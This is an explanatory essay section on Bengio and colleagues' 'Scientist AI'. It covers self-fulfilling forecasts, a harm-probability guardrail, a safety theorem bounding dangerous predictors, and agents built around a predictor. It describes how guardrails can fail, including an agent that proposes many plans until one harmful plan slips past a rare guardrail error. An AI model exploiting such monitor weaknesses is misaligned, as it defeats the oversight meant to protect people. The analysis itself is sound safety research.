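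This answer leaves out the self-fulfilling forecast of 90 percent. Heitzig offers a variant whose interval includes the no-answer probability and every fixed point, but in the bank example that interval would have to cover at least 10 to 90 percent. The method also requires the oracle to estimate how people would react to every set it might report, and Heitzig takes these estimates as given.

### The guardrail and the safety theorem

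The scaffold in Scientist AI also includes a guardrail. People specify a harmful event, and the predictor estimates its probability with and without releasing the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. In the bank example, a 90 percent forecast raises the log-odds of a run by 3.6 compared with no forecast, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 blocks it. A 10 percent forecast reduces the risk and passes. This comparison assumes that withholding the answer is the safe option, which may not be true of a flood warning.

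The predictor might still make errors that let harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers, taken together, raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a limit A compared with never answering. The exact posterior is the judge of this increase. They then sort predictors into bands according to their training loss and prove that, at every step of training,

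probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof sums over the bands and uses little beyond these definitions. It requires that C be finite and that training not produce predictors that were impossible at the start.

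The result is therefore only as strong as the case that C and R are small, and neither can be calculated in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. For R, they consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could cause serious harm only by misjudging 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgment independently had a 1 percent chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one mistaken belief about what harms people could produce most of these misjudgments at once, and R might then be much larger. In their appendix, they acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors follow directions in which predictors commonly vary.

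A simpler result doesn't need C or R. As the predictor approaches the exact posterior, the risk from its guarded answers approaches the risk from the posterior's guarded answers. This is safe only if the posterior's risk is below A. That is a separate assumption, because many small increases can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01 and the increases were additive, the chance of harm could rise from one in a million to about 2 percent.

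Both results also rely on the posterior to detect danger. If malign hypotheses dominate the exact posterior, or the data contain too little information about a hazard, the guarantee can hold while the real risk is high. So hypothesis weights matter here too, even though training does not reward the predictor for influence.

### A predictor inside an agent

The main objection to Scientist AI is that people want predictions in order to act. A program that proposes plans, uses a predictor to estimate their consequences and carries out the best one is an agent, even if the predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but reply that the agency is then in the scaffold, whose goals and rules people can inspect. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt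 an essential service or create a new weakness. The system compares these estimates with fixed safety limits and decides whether to proceed, ask a person or choose a safer alternative.

The reply answers the concern that the predictor might distort its forecasts to bring about some outcome. It doesn't show that the whole system is safe, and Bengio and colleagues leave for future work both deliberately misleading questions and agents built on the predictor. An agent that searches for plans can find the predictor's rare mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that independently proposes 10,000 such plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

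Predictions about actions that nobody takes also stay untested. When the guardrail blocks a patch, nobody sees what the patch would have done, so a false alarm can last as long as the shop owner's mistaken belief about her new price. When the guardrail wrongly lets a patch through, the damage the patch causes is the evidence that the forecast was wrong.
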